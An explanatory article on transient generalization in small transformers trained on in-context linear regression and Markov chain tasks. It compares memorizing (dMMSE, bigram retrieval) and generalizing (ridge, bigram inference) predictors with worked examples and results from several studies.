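# Transient generalization in in-context regression and Markov chain tasks

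## The regression task and its two best predictors

Transient generalization is a pattern in the training of small transformers, the type of neural network behind today's language models. When researchers train such a network on problems from a fixed pool, for a while it also solves problems from outside the pool nearly as well as any method could. Later in the same run, with the data and objective unchanged, it loses that ability and specializes in problems from the pool. The pattern appears in toy settings, where researchers can work out the best possible answer to every problem and compare the network's answer with it. Two of these settings are linear regression and predicting Markov chains, random sequences in which each state depends only on the one before.

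### In-context learning

In-context learning means inferring a task from examples in the input and applying it, without changing the network's weights (the numbers that training adjusts). The term comes from work on large language models. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) tested GPT-3 without updating its weights, typically placing 10 to 100 demonstrations in its input. *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* (Garg, Tsipras and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a language model completing "maison → house, chat → cat, chien →" with "dog".

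It is hard to know which tasks a language model's training text contained, so a model that answers correctly might have inferred the task from the prompt or learned it during training. Garg and colleagues therefore trained transformers from scratch on sequences of numbers, where the experimenter chooses every task.

A transformer of this kind predicts the next item at every position in a sequence, using only that position and the ones before it. At each training step, a program generates a batch of random sequences, measures how far the predictions are from the true next items, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. Garg and colleagues used 64 sequences per step for 500,000 steps. The weights are fixed after training, so the model can adapt to a new sequence only within a single pass over it.

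### The regression task

Later work mostly builds on the set-up of Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*. A task is a vector $w$ of $d$ numbers, drawn from a standard Gaussian distribution (each number has mean 0 and variance 1). A sequence for that task alternates inputs and outputs, $x_1, y_1, \dots, x_L, y_L$. Each input $x_i$ is another vector of $d$ Gaussian numbers, and each output is

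$$y_i = w^\top x_i + \varepsilon_i,$$

where $\varepsilon_i$ is Gaussian noise with variance σ². The network never receives $w$. At each position it must predict the next $y$ from the new $x$ and the pairs that came before. One sequence thus poses $L$ problems, from a blind guess at $y_1$ to a guess at $y_L$ with $L-1$ solved examples to go on. The loss is the squared error, averaged over those $L$ guesses. In the standard runs $d$ is 8, $L$ is 16 and σ² is 0.25.

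(Noise levels do not always compare directly between papers. Some authors shrink the inputs so that $w^\top x$ has variance 1 instead of $d$. At $d = 8$, the same σ² then means eight times as much noise relative to the signal.)

Garg and colleagues drew a new task vector $w$ for every sequence. Raventós and colleagues changed only this step. They drew a fixed pool of M tasks before training, where M is the task diversity. Every training sequence uses a task picked at random from this pool, with fresh inputs and fresh noise. Their base model trained on batches of 256 sequences for 500,000 steps, or 128 million sequences in total. With a pool of 1,024 tasks, each task appears in about 125,000 sequences, no two of which are alike, so storing sequences would be useless. A network can usefully store only the task vectors, and "memorizing" in this literature means storing them.

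In-distribution loss is a network's error on sequences from the M pool tasks, and out-of-distribution loss is its error on sequences from tasks newly sampled from the Gaussian. The inputs and noise are always fresh, so in-distribution loss is already a test error, and it is also the quantity that training minimizes. If a network gets worse on new tasks, any overfitting is therefore to the particular tasks drawn for the pool, rather than to individual training examples as in textbook overfitting.

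### Priors, posteriors and the posterior mean

The best prediction depends on which tasks are possible and how likely each one is. A prior gives each possible task a probability before any examples arrive. Bayes' rule multiplies each task's prior probability by the likelihood of the observed outputs under that task, then rescales the results to sum to one. This gives the posterior, and the posterior mean is the average of all tasks weighted by posterior probability.

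Under squared error, no predictor beats the posterior mean. Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022), in *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?*, give the short argument. Fix a context, meaning the examples so far plus the new input. The next output $y$ is still uncertain, and the single number with the smallest expected squared distance from an uncertain quantity is its mean. Write $m$ for that mean and $f$ for any other prediction. Then

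$$\mathbb{E}[(f-y)^2] = \mathbb{E}[(m-y)^2] + (f-m)^2,$$

with both expectations taken given the context. The cross term vanishes because $y - m$ averages to zero. Since the noise also averages to zero and the output is linear in $w$, the best prediction is simply $\hat{w}^\top x$, where $\hat{w}$ is the posterior mean of the task vector.

Panwar, Ahuja and Goyal (2023) conclude in *In-Context Learning through the Bayesian Prism* that an ideal transformer, with unlimited data and compute, would output the posterior mean under the task distribution that generated its training sequences.

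### Two priors, two formulas

Both predictors need the likelihood. With Gaussian noise, the likelihood of the examples so far under a task $w$ is proportional to

$$\exp\Big(-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_i (y_i - w^\top x_i)^2\Big),$$

so a task loses weight exponentially as its squared errors on the examples add up.

Take first the prior that matches training, with probability 1/M on each pool task $w_1, \dots, w_M$ and zero everywhere else. The equal priors cancel, and the posterior mean is

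$$\hat{w}_{\text{dMMSE}} = \frac{\sum_{m=1}^{M} \exp\big(-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_i (y_i - w_m^\top x_i)^2\big)\, w_m}{\sum_{m=1}^{M} \exp\big(-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_i (y_i - w_m^\top x_i)^2\big)}.$$

The discrete minimum mean squared error predictor (dMMSE) averages the tasks in the pool, weighting each by how well it fits the context. With no examples, it returns the unweighted mean of the pool. After enough clean examples, it returns nearly a single stored task.

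Now put the Gaussian itself in place of the pool. Its density is proportional to $\exp(-\frac{1}{2}\|w\|^2)$. Stack the inputs so far as the rows of a matrix $X$ and the outputs in a vector $y$. Multiplying prior and likelihood gives a posterior proportional to

$$\exp\Big(-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\big[\,\|y - Xw\|^2 + \sigma^2\|w\|^2\,\big]\Big).$$

The bracket is quadratic in $w$, so the posterior is again Gaussian, and the mean of a Gaussian sits at its peak. The peak is where the bracket is smallest. Setting the derivative to zero yields

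$$\hat{w}_{\text{ridge}} = (X^\top X + \sigma^2 I)^{-1} X^\top y.$$

This is ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty on large weights. Akyürek and colleagues give the size of the penalty in general as the noise variance divided by the prior variance, which here is σ². With no examples, ridge predicts zero. The formula doesn't use the pool tasks, so the same calculation works for any $w$.

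Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025) call the two the memorizing predictor and the generalizing predictor in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*. The names also apply to other tasks, including Markov chains. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) point out in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* that recognizing a stored chain takes a shorter sequence than estimating an unfamiliar one.

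### A pool of two tasks

A one-dimensional example is enough to show how the predictors differ. The pool contains two tasks, $w = +1$ and $w = -1$, and σ² = 0.25, so $1/(2\sigma^2) = 2$.

Suppose the true task is 0.5, which is not in the pool, and the context holds one example with no noise, $x = 1$ and $y = 0.5$. Task +1 misses the output by 0.5 and gets weight $\exp(-2 \times 0.25) \approx 0.607$. Task −1 misses by 1.5 and gets $\exp(-2 \times 2.25) \approx 0.011$. After rescaling, the weights are about 0.98 and 0.02, so dMMSE estimates 0.98 − 0.02 = 0.96. Ridge estimates $0.5/(1 + 0.25) = 0.40$.

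More examples move dMMSE's prediction closer to the wrong answer. After four identical examples, the odds overwhelmingly favour +1, and the prediction rounds to 1.00. Ridge predicts $2/(4 + 0.25) = 0.47$ and would approach 0.5 with more such examples.

If the true task is instead +1, with one example $x = 1$, $y = 1$, dMMSE is nearly perfect, while ridge still shrinks its estimate toward zero.

| True task | Examples | dMMSE estimate | Ridge estimate |
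|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (new) | one, with y = 0.5 | 0.96 | 0.40 |
| 0.5 (new) | four, each with y = 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.47 |
| +1 (in the pool) | one, with y = 1 | 0.999 | 0.80 |

These contexts happen to have no noise, so averaging over the noise in a single example at $x = 1$ gives a fairer comparison. When the task is +1 or −1, the mean squared error of the estimate is about 0.07 for dMMSE and 0.20 for ridge. When the task is a new draw from the Gaussian, the error is about 0.43 for dMMSE and still 0.20 for ridge.

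That ridge scores the same in both cases is no accident of the example. Lu, Letey and colleagues (2024), in *Asymptotic theory of in-context learning by linear attention*, note that ridge works from a single context and cannot distinguish a pool task from a fresh one, since both come from the same Gaussian. Its expected error is therefore identical on the two. (For one particular pool the figures can differ a little. They agree on average over pools.)

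### Why dMMSE always has the lower training loss

Ridge has a higher training loss than dMMSE for every finite M. The posterior mean on pool sequences is dMMSE, so by the identity for squared error, any other predictor's training loss equals that of dMMSE plus the average squared difference between their predictions. That difference cannot be zero for ridge, because a dMMSE estimate is a weighted average of pool vectors and stays within the region they enclose, while a noisy enough context can push the ridge estimate anywhere. In the two-task case, ridge's excess loss after one example is 0.20 − 0.07 = 0.13.

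On new tasks, ridge is the posterior mean instead, and dMMSE's expected squared error is higher than ridge's by the average squared difference between their predictions. Raventós and colleagues also use mean squared differences to identify what a trained network is doing, comparing its predictions with those of each formula.

Using ridge instead of dMMSE adds less training loss as the pool grows. Dividing the numerator and denominator of the dMMSE formula by M turns each into an average over M independent draws from the Gaussian. As M increases, these averages approach the corresponding integrals over the whole Gaussian, and the ratio of those integrals is the ridge estimate. Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) state in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* that dMMSE converges to ridge for any fixed context, so ridge is approximately optimal for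 training when the pool is large. They also state that at every finite M a network can still lower its training loss by specializing to the pool.

The convergence is also slow, at least on new tasks. With a very long context, dMMSE effectively returns the pool task nearest to the true one, and the error this adds on new tasks is the squared distance between the two. Lu and colleagues, who treat the tasks as points on a sphere, find that this squared distance falls as $M^{-2/(d-1)}$. At $d = 8$, halving it takes about eleven times as many tasks, and reaching a given accuracy requires a pool that grows exponentially with $d$. The two predictors therefore differ measurably on new tasks over a wide range of pool sizes, and an experimenter can tell which one a network resembles.

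### The puzzle

Training lowers only the in-distribution loss, which does not measure performance on new tasks. For any finite task pool, dMMSE minimizes this loss. It treats every context as coming from a task in the pool, even when the context comes from a task outside it. Turnbull and Simon (2026) therefore call generalization under these conditions "rather paradoxical" in *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning*.

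Transformers generalize to new tasks anyway. Garg and colleagues found an early hint of this in a noiseless version of the task with $d = 20$. They trained a network on only 10,000 distinct task vectors, and with 40 examples in the context it predicted new tasks about as well as a network trained on unlimited vectors. Its error was below 0.001, while even the best-matching training vector would have given an error of about 0.5. In later experiments with noise, networks trained on a large enough pool of task vectors matched ridge at the end of training, while networks trained on medium-sized pools approached ridge and then moved toward dMMSE.

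An explanation must cover both why ridge appears at all and why it might then fade. Carroll and colleagues observe that if dMMSE has the lower loss, it is unsurprising that dMMSE eventually replaces ridge, but the lower loss doesn't explain why ridge comes first. A preference for simple solutions might explain that, but then it is unclear why the preference should give way later in the same run.

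Limited capacity, the obvious explanation, is also incomplete. A small network may be unable to store a large pool, but there are countless ways to fall short of dMMSE, and most of them would also do badly on new tasks. Wurgaft and colleagues ask why, among all the solutions that underfit the pool, the network should learn the one that matches the distribution the pool came from.

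## What was observed in regression: the diversity threshold and transient ridge

### Larger and larger pools

Raventós and colleagues trained a separate transformer for each of many pool sizes, up to about a million tasks (M = $2^{20}$), and compared each trained network with dMMSE and ridge. Their base network uses the GPT-2 design, with 8 layers, 2 attention heads per layer and 128 numbers representing each position. A small version has 4 layers and 64 numbers per position. In the main sweep, every base network trained on 128 million sequences regardless of pool size, so larger pools had fewer sequences per task (two million with 64 tasks, about 120 with a million).

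With pools of up to about 64 tasks ($2^6$), the networks behaved like dMMSE at the end of training. Their error was close to the lowest possible on pool tasks and well above ridge's on new tasks. With larger pools, their errors on both kinds of task moved away from dMMSE's and toward ridge's, so they did worse than dMMSE on pool tasks and better on new ones.

Even a perfect memorizer would show some of this, because dMMSE itself approaches ridge as the pool grows. But the networks reached ridge with much smaller pools. At M = $2^{15}$ they did about as well as ridge on new tasks, while dMMSE still did significantly worse. Regression improved on earlier work by providing formulas for both predictors, which an experimenter needs to tell whether a network has diverged from dMMSE or still matches it as dMMSE approaches ridge. Wurgaft and colleagues credit Louis Kirsch and colleagues with first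 demonstrating, on a toy classification task, that task diversity matters in this way.

### More data can push either way

The errors change gradually with M, so they alone do not reveal a threshold. Raventós and colleagues located one by training the networks on more data from the same pools, raising the batch size from 256 to 512 and then to 1,024. With 16,384 tasks, this increased the number of sequences per task from about 7,800 to about 31,000. More training on the same tasks should favour memorization, so one would expect every network to move toward dMMSE.

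Below $2^{14}$ (16,384) tasks, the networks did move toward dMMSE. From $2^{15}$ (32,768) tasks upward, additional data brought them closer to ridge on both pool tasks and new ones, even though dMMSE would have given a lower training loss. Raventós and colleagues therefore put the base network's threshold between $2^{14}$ and $2^{15}$ tasks, and they found the small network's between $2^{11}$ and $2^{12}$ (2,048 and 4,096).

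The threshold defined this way marks where the effect of more data changes direction, and a network below it can already generalize fairly well. At 1,024 tasks, the base network beat dMMSE on new tasks but did not yet match ridge, and more data then moved it away from ridge.

A larger batch also gives a less noisy estimate of how to change the weights. As a check, the same researchers kept the batch at 256 and doubled the number of steps, and the threshold did not move. They also compared batches of 128, 256 and 512 sequences, adjusting the steps so that each run used the same total number of sequences. Batch size made practically no difference to how far the trained networks were from dMMSE and ridge. At least within this range, the number of sequences per task seems to be what matters.

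They infer from these results that, with unlimited sequences per task, the gradual change would become sudden, with dMMSE on one side of the threshold and ridge on the other. They are extrapolating from a fourfold range of data in the base network, though the small network's threshold also held when they extended training to two million steps.

### What the networks above the threshold compute

A network could have a low average error on new tasks and still depend on the pool, for example if it did well only near the tasks it had stored. Raventós and colleagues tested this by moving between pairs of pool tasks in small steps, mixing the two vectors in changing proportions and rescaling each mixture to the average of their lengths. The midpoint is usually far from every pool task.

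With 32 tasks in the pool, the network's error followed dMMSE's along the whole path and was much higher than ridge's in the middle. With 1,024 tasks, its error was between theirs. With 32,768 tasks, its error matched ridge's even at the midpoint, where dMMSE still failed.

A network might instead store the pool imprecisely, blurring each task enough to cover the gaps between them. To test this, they replaced each pool task in the dMMSE prior with a small Gaussian cloud and chose the width that gave the lowest error on new tasks. This smoothed dMMSE did better than the original, but the transformer still beat it from $2^{13}$ tasks upward. The test covers only round clouds of equal width, so it is evidence against the simplest kind of imprecise memory but does not exclude every other kind.

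The threshold also appears when ridge regression is not the best predictor for new tasks, so the result does not depend on a special affinity between transformers and ridge. The researchers tested this by drawing the components of each task from a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails than a Gaussian. They replaced ridge as the standard with a network trained on unlimited Laplace tasks. The threshold again fell between $2^{14}$ and $2^{15}$, and above it more data improved performance on new tasks. The networks seem to learn the distribution from which the pool was drawn, whether it is Gaussian or Laplace.

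Networks trained on large pools appear to end up near the solution that unlimited tasks produce, in their weights as well as their predictions. To test this for the small network, the researchers trained two copies from the same starting weights, one on a finite pool and one on unlimited tasks, and averaged them weight by weight. Averaging usually produces a network that performs poorly if the two copies have settled on unrelated solutions. The averaged network's training loss was nearly as low as that of the two originals for pools of about $2^{13}$ tasks or more, but much higher for smaller pools.

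Raventós and colleagues call in-context learning above the threshold "non-Bayesian", referring to a proposal by Sang Michael Xie and colleagues that in-context learning is Bayesian inference over the tasks in the training data. On that account, a network trained on a finite pool should end at dMMSE, but above the threshold it doesn't. The term makes sense only relative to the pool, since ridge is also Bayesian, under the Gaussian prior.

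### Generalization that fades during training

Raventós and colleagues also measured how far the small network's predictions were from ridge's throughout training. For most pools below the threshold, the distance fell to a minimum and then grew again as the network approached dMMSE. Larger pools reached the minimum later, at a step roughly proportional to $M^{0.47}$, so quadrupling the number of tasks nearly doubled the time. With more than $2^{10}$ tasks, the distance fell throughout training. They treated the minimum mainly as the best point to stop training, and the break in the scaling as further evidence of a threshold.

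Panwar and colleagues made the fall and rise itself their subject and called it "forgetting". They copied the set-up of the base network, including its size, batch, number of steps and noise, with up to 15 examples in the context. They trained one network for each power of two from 2 to $2^{20}$ tasks and recorded in-distribution and out-of-distribution loss along the way. The runs fall into four groups:

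| Tasks in the pool | Out-of-distribution loss during training | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| $2^1$ to $2^3$ | never improves on its starting value | agrees with dMMSE |
| $2^4$ to $2^6$ | falls part of the way, then rises | agrees with dMMSE |
| $2^7$ to $2^{11}$ | falls to ridge's level, then rises | between dMMSE and ridge |
| $2^{12}$ to $2^{20}$ | stays equal to in-distribution loss | agrees with ridge |

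(In the main text, Panwar and colleagues describe the group from $2^4$ to $2^6$ as showing no forgetting. Their appendix and their loss curves show that it does, after generalization that was only partial.)

In the third group, the network at its minimum does equally well on pool tasks and new tasks. With 256 tasks, for instance, its loss on new tasks matched ridge's at every context length, and later rose to roughly halfway between ridge's and dMMSE's.

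Because ridge is the posterior mean on new tasks, a network can match ridge's loss there only by making nearly the same predictions on typical sequences. The network could still compute those predictions in a different way.

The last group in the table begins at $2^{12}$ tasks, well below the threshold of $2^{14}$ to $2^{15}$ that Raventós and colleagues reported for a network of the same size. The two figures probably measure different things. Panwar and colleagues sorted their runs by whether the loss matched ridge's within a single training length. Raventós and colleagues tested whether additional data moves the predictions toward ridge or away from it. Their test could detect a slow drift away from ridge that is too small to see on a loss curve.

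Panwar and colleagues tested whether the forgetting was a side effect of how they trained the network. In the base set-up, the learning rate, which scales each adjustment to the weights, rises for the first half of the run and then falls. They repeated the run with 128 tasks at several learning rates, with and without this schedule. The shape and extent of the forgetting changed, but it occurred in every run. They also tried 3 and 16 dimensions instead of 8, scaling the noise to match, and found more forgetting in higher dimensions. Forgetting also occurred in networks of several sizes.

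Panwar and colleagues also saw forgetting in two other families of problems, where the pool consists of types of function instead of single task vectors. In one, each type is a set of 10 of the 55 possible second-degree terms in 10 variables, such as $x_1x_2$ or $x_3^2$, and every sequence gets fresh random coefficients for those terms. In the other, each type is a set of three frequencies out of twenty. A network can memorize which combinations occur in training, but it still has to infer the coefficients from the context. These networks also had 12 layers and no explicit encoding of position, so the effect does not require the architecture that Raventós and colleagues used. Panwar and colleagues concentrate on plain linear regression because the forgetting is cleanest there.

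### Transient ridge

Carroll and colleagues replicated the result and named it "transient ridge". Their main network is shallower and wider than the base network, with 2 layers, 4 attention heads per layer, 512 numbers per position and 2.65 million weights. The task has the usual $d$ = 8 and $L$ = 16, but half the noise variance, σ² = 0.125. They trained for 150,000 steps on batches of 1,024 sequences, or about 154 million sequences per run, comparable to the 128 million in the earlier sweep.

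The 24 runs all started from the same weights. Their pools ranged from a single task to $2^{15}$ tasks, and one run had unlimited tasks. The pools were nested, with each pool containing every task in the smaller ones. One task therefore belonged to every pool, so the researchers could test all the networks on identical sequences that were in-distribution for each of them.

At the end of training, the networks trained on up to 128 tasks approximated dMMSE, and those trained on 362 or more approximated ridge. The networks trained on 182 and 256 tasks, the only sizes tested in between, ended between the two predictors. They were also the only ones still improving, very slowly, when training stopped, so they may have ended there because their training was unfinished.

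Transience was clear from 16 to 128 tasks. Out-of-distribution loss fell toward ridge's level and then rose to dMMSE's. With 6 or 8 tasks there was only a partial dip, and with 182 or 256 only a partial rise. The lowest out-of-distribution loss came early in the run:

| Tasks in the pool | Step with the lowest out-of-distribution loss (of 150,000) |
|---|---|
| 16 | 2,570 |
| 32 | 3,180 |
| 64 | 9,200 |
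| 128 | 14,700 |
| 256 | 29,700 |

With 16 tasks, the network performed best on new tasks after less than 2 percent of training, and even with 128 tasks it took only about 10 percent. Testing only finished networks would have missed this early peak. The best step does not grow smoothly with the number of tasks, and it jumps from 3,300 at 46 tasks to 9,200 at 64.

In these runs the learning rate rose for the first 50,000 steps and then stayed constant. Every minimum in the table falls during the rise, when earlier steps change the weights less than later ones, so comparing the step numbers requires some care. The rising learning rate is unlikely to be the general cause of the network's move away from ridge, since Panwar and colleagues also saw forgetting in runs without a schedule.

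Carroll and colleagues' networks end at ridge with 362 tasks, far fewer than the original threshold of 16,384 or more. They caution that some results are not directly comparable because their network has a different shape. The noise, learning-rate schedule and criterion also differ, since they classify a network by what it resembles at the end of training. Three smaller two-layer networks behaved much like the main one.

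### Following predictions through training

Out-of-distribution loss leaves open whether anything changes on the pool tasks. Carroll and colleagues examined this with joint trajectory principal component analysis, which turns the training histories of many networks into curves on a single map. It works as follows:

1. Take 512 fixed sequences from the task that all the pools share. A network makes 16 predictions on each, or 8,192 in total. Treat this list of numbers as one point in a space with 8,192 dimensions.
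2. Repeat this at 2,203 moments in each of the 24 training runs. The result is about 53,000 points, and the points from one run trace out that network's path.
3. Subtract the average of all the points. Find the direction in which the points spread out most (the first principal component), and then the direction at right angles to it with the most remaining spread (the second).
4. Plot every point by its position along these two directions, so that each run becomes a curve on a flat map.
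5. Calculate the 8,192 predictions of ridge, and of dMMSE for each pool size, and mark these on the map as well.

Carroll and colleagues chose the two directions from the networks' predictions alone and added ridge and dMMSE afterwards, so the method does not force either direction to separate the two formulas.

The first component follows the loss on the shared task and mostly reflects how far along training is. The second tracks the difference between dMMSE and ridge. On the map, the paths of networks trained with very small pools go straight to dMMSE. As the pool grows, the path bends further toward ridge before turning back to dMMSE. Above the threshold, the path goes to ridge and stays there.

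The turning points along the second component coincide with the minima in out-of-distribution loss, even though the map contains no sequences from new tasks. Transient ridge is therefore also a change in how the network handles its training tasks. For a time, its predictions on those tasks are close to ridge's, although better predictions are available.

The third, fourth and fifth predictions in each sequence contribute most to the second component. At that stage the context has too few examples to determine the eight unknown numbers in the task vector, so the prior has a large influence. The two formulas give increasingly similar answers later in the sequence, so they would have been much harder to tell apart if only the final prediction, after 15 examples, had been scored.

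The map's two components account for only 27.5 percent of the variance in the predictions, so paths that meet on the map may be far apart in other directions. Carroll and colleagues partly make up for this by also using the full set of predictions to measure distances to dMMSE and ridge, which they use to judge which networks approximate which formula.

A more awkward problem is that principal component analysis can produce smooth curves with turning points even from a purely random walk, so the bend toward ridge could be an artefact. Carroll and colleagues say they treat it as real only because the out-of-distribution loss, which does not depend on the analysis, turns at the same time. The curves also depend on which moments in training are sampled. Sampling densely early in training gives much the same curves as their full set, whereas evenly spaced moments give noticeably different ones.

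### The same pattern by other measures and in another task

All these comparisons use predictions, but two very different posteriors can give the same prediction. In the pool with only the tasks +1 and −1, for example, dMMSE and ridge both predict zero before any examples arrive. In *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?*, Aswadi, Ma and Wei (2026) therefore tried to recover the whole posterior from a trained network.

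Their networks output a probability distribution over the next $y$ instead of a single number. The researchers start from a context of eight examples, draw a new input at random, sample an output from the network's distribution, and add the pair to the sequence. After repeating this many times, they fit a task vector to the sequence by least squares. Each run yields one sample of the task implied by the network's predictions, and many runs approximate the network's posterior over tasks.

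With 32 tasks in the pool, the recovered posterior was first close to the one for the Gaussian prior and later moved toward the one for the pool, as did the predictions. The diversity threshold also appeared in the recovered posteriors as the pool grew. However, when a network trained on eight tasks was given a context from a new task, the recovered posterior matched neither the one for the Gaussian prior nor the one for the pool. Aswadi and colleagues do not know whether such a network departs from both or whether the conditions the method requires fail to hold in this case.

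Turnbull and Simon found the pattern in kernel regression, a method that fits combinations of fixed features, so it does not depend on transformers either.

Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) had reported a similar loss in a classification task in *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*. Their transformers received eight labelled images of handwritten characters and had to label a ninth. Each character kept the same label throughout training, and the eight images always included examples of the ninth image's character. A network could therefore solve the training task either by copying the label from the context or by storing it in its weights.

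To see whether a network was copying, Singh and colleagues gave the characters random new labels, which it could predict only by copying. Accuracy on this test rose and later declined, while the training loss kept falling. Earlier work with the same settings had stopped after 500,000 steps, before accuracy peaked. They ran most of their experiments for 50 million steps.

What disappears differs somewhat between classification and regression. The classifiers came to rely on stored labels and stopped using the examples in the context. A regression network that has moved to dMMSE still needs the examples, because they determine which of the stored tasks apply.

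## What was observed with Markov chains: four algorithms and a passing bigram phase

Order carries much of the information in a Markov chain, whereas the examples in a regression sequence can come in any order because each one gives separate evidence about the same task vector. A network trained on Markov chains can use the order or ignore it, and in either case it can memorize or generalize.

### Transition matrices and long-run frequencies

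A Markov chain moves among $k$ states, and the probability of the next state depends only on the current one. The entry $T_{ij}$ of the transition matrix $T$ is the probability of moving from state $i$ to state $j$, so each row sums to one. In this setting, a task is a transition matrix.

Over a long run, a typical chain spends a stable share of its time in each state. These shares form the stationary distribution $\pi$, which satisfies

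$$\pi_j = \sum_i \pi_i T_{ij}.$$

In words, one more step leaves the share of each state unchanged. A chain that moves from A to B with probability 0.2 and from B to A with probability 0.6 spends three quarters of its time in A. So does a chain with probabilities 0.1 and 0.3, although it changes state half as often. You therefore can't work out the transition matrix just from how common each state is.

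At each position, the network outputs a probability for every possible next state. The loss is the cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the state that actually came next. The best prediction again comes from a posterior, this time by averaging the transition probabilities of all the possible chains. If $p$ is that average and $q$ is any other prediction, then using $q$ adds an expected loss of

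$$\sum_j p_j \log \frac{p_j}{q_j}.$$

This quantity is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. It is zero when the two predictions agree and positive otherwise, so it measures how much they differ, as the squared difference did in regression. By the same argument, the memorizing predictor has the lowest training loss for any finite pool of chains.

### A new chain for every sequence

In *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads*, Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2024) studied the case with no pool, where every training sequence came from a newly drawn chain. The chains usually had two or three states, and each sequence was 100 states long. They drew each row of the transition matrix from a uniform Dirichlet distribution, which makes every set of probabilities that sum to one equally likely. Most of their networks had only two attention layers between input and output. Attention is the operation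 a transformer uses to bring information from earlier positions to the current one.

The generalizing predictor for this task has a simple form. Let $c_{ij}$ be the number of times the context moves from $i$ to $j$, and $N_i$ the total number of moves out of $i$. Given these counts, the posterior for row $i$ is another Dirichlet distribution, with mean

$$\hat{T}_{ij} = \frac{c_{ij} + 1}{N_i + k}.$$

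The formula gives the observed frequencies after adding one imaginary move from $i$ to every state. Statisticians call this add-one smoothing. A pair of adjacent states is a bigram, so this is bigram inference. (Edelman and colleagues draw the first state from the stationary distribution, so it is a faint clue to the chain that the formula leaves out. The difference becomes negligible in long contexts.)

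A cruder method counts single states, or unigrams, and predicts each state in proportion to how often it has occurred. In effect, it estimates the stationary distribution and uses that distribution in place of every row of the matrix.

The networks began by giving every state the same probability. Their loss then dropped quickly to the level of the unigram method, stayed near it for a long time, and suddenly dropped again to near the optimum. KL divergences between the networks' predictions and those of each method confirmed this sequence. Ten networks with different random seeds went through the same stages, although the second drop came at different times. When the next state depended on the two before it, a larger network predicted from unigrams, then bigrams, and finally trigrams.

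Networks with one attention layer never did better than the unigram level, even after eight times as much training. Bigram inference needs two steps. The two-layer networks performed them with a statistical induction head, a circuit that finds earlier occurrences of the current state and averages what followed them.

To test whether the unigram stage helps or hinders the learning of bigram inference, Edelman and colleagues trained networks on two-state chains that spend about half their time in each state, which makes counting single states useless. These networks learned bigram inference much faster and without the long plateau, even when tested on the original chains. The authors take this as evidence that the simpler solution delays the better one. However, the bigrams in these chains were also more informative, which may have contributed to the faster learning. The probability of a given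 next state differs between the two rows of the transition matrix by about 1/2 on average, against 1/3 in the original chains.

Without a pool, the model has nothing to memorize, and bigram inference is the best available method. *Markov Chain Estimation with In-Context Learning* (2025) points out that this design assumes unlimited data.

### A fixed pool of chains

In *Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning*, Park, Lubana and colleagues (2024) drew a fixed pool of M transition matrices before training, as Raventós and colleagues had done with regression tasks. The chains had 10 states, the sequences were 512 states long, and M ranged from 4 to 2,048 in powers of two. They trained a two-layer transformer for about 108,000 steps on batches of 128 sequences, or roughly 14 million sequences per run.

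Park and colleagues also drew the frequencies of the chains in the pool at random, so some chains appear much more often than others, but they report that the precise values had no interesting effect.

To measure error, they compare whole matrices. They take 10 contexts of 400 states from one chain, each ending in a different state. The network's prediction after each context fills one row of a predicted matrix. They compute the KL divergence between each predicted row and the true row, weight the rows by the stationary distribution, and average over 30 chains, either from the pool or newly drawn. (Their divergence puts the prediction first, the reverse of the formula above, so it is not exactly the extra training loss. Both are zero only for a perfect prediction.)

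### Four algorithms

Park and colleagues describe the networks' behaviour with four algorithms. Each algorithm uses either unigrams or bigrams. Each also either estimates the next state from the context alone, which they call inference, or uses the context to pick out stored chains, which they call retrieval.

Let $i$ be the current state, $t$ the length of the context and $c_j$ the number of times state $j$ occurs in it. The probabilities that the two inference algorithms give to $j$ as the next state are

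$$\text{unigram inference: } \frac{c_j}{t}, \qquad \text{bigram inference: } \frac{c_{ij}+1}{N_i+k}.$$

Both retrieval algorithms average the stored transition probabilities:

$$\frac{\sum_{m=1}^{M} q_m \mathcal{L}_m \, T_m(i,j)}{\sum_{m=1}^{M} q_m \mathcal{L}_m}.$$

Here $T_m(i,j)$ is the probability that stored chain $m$ moves from $i$ to $j$, $q_m$ is that chain's frequency in training, and $\mathcal{L}_m$ is a likelihood that measures how well it fits the context. The expression has the same form as dMMSE. The two retrieval algorithms differ only in the likelihood. With $\pi_m$ as the stationary distribution of chain $m$ and $x_1, \dots, x_t$ as the context, they use

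$$\text{unigram retrieval: } \mathcal{L}_m = \prod_{s=1}^{t} \pi_m(x_s), \qquad \text{bigram retrieval: } \mathcal{L}_m = \prod_{s=2}^{t} T_m(x_{s-1}, x_s).$$

Unigram retrieval identifies a chain by how common each state is, but uses that chain's transition probabilities to predict the next state.

Ignoring the small clue that the first state gives about the task, bigram retrieval is the memorizing predictor and bigram inference is the generalizing predictor. Unigram retrieval and unigram inference are rougher versions of these two. Like ridge regression, the inference algorithms have the same expected error on new tasks as on pool tasks.

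### The context A B A B A

A pool of two chains is enough for all four algorithms to give different predictions. Both chains have the states A and B and are equally common in training. At each step, one chain switches state with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.1. Given the context A B A B A, each algorithm estimates the probability that the next state is B.

- **Unigram inference.** Two of the five states are B, so the answer is 2/5 = 0.40.
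- **Bigram inference.** The context leaves A twice and goes to B both times. With add-one smoothing, the answer is (2 + 1)/(2 + 2) = 0.75.
- **Unigram retrieval.** Both chains spend half their time in each state, so they fit the counts equally well. The answer is the plain average of 0.9 and 0.1, which is 0.50.
- **Bigram retrieval.** All four moves are switches. The likelihood is $0.9^4 \approx 0.656$ for the first chain and $0.1^4 = 0.0001$ for the second, so the first gets nearly all the weight and the answer is 0.90.

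If the sequence did come from the first chain, bigram retrieval gives the correct answer after only four moves. Bigram inference takes much longer, and its answer still averages only 0.86 after 20 moves out of A.

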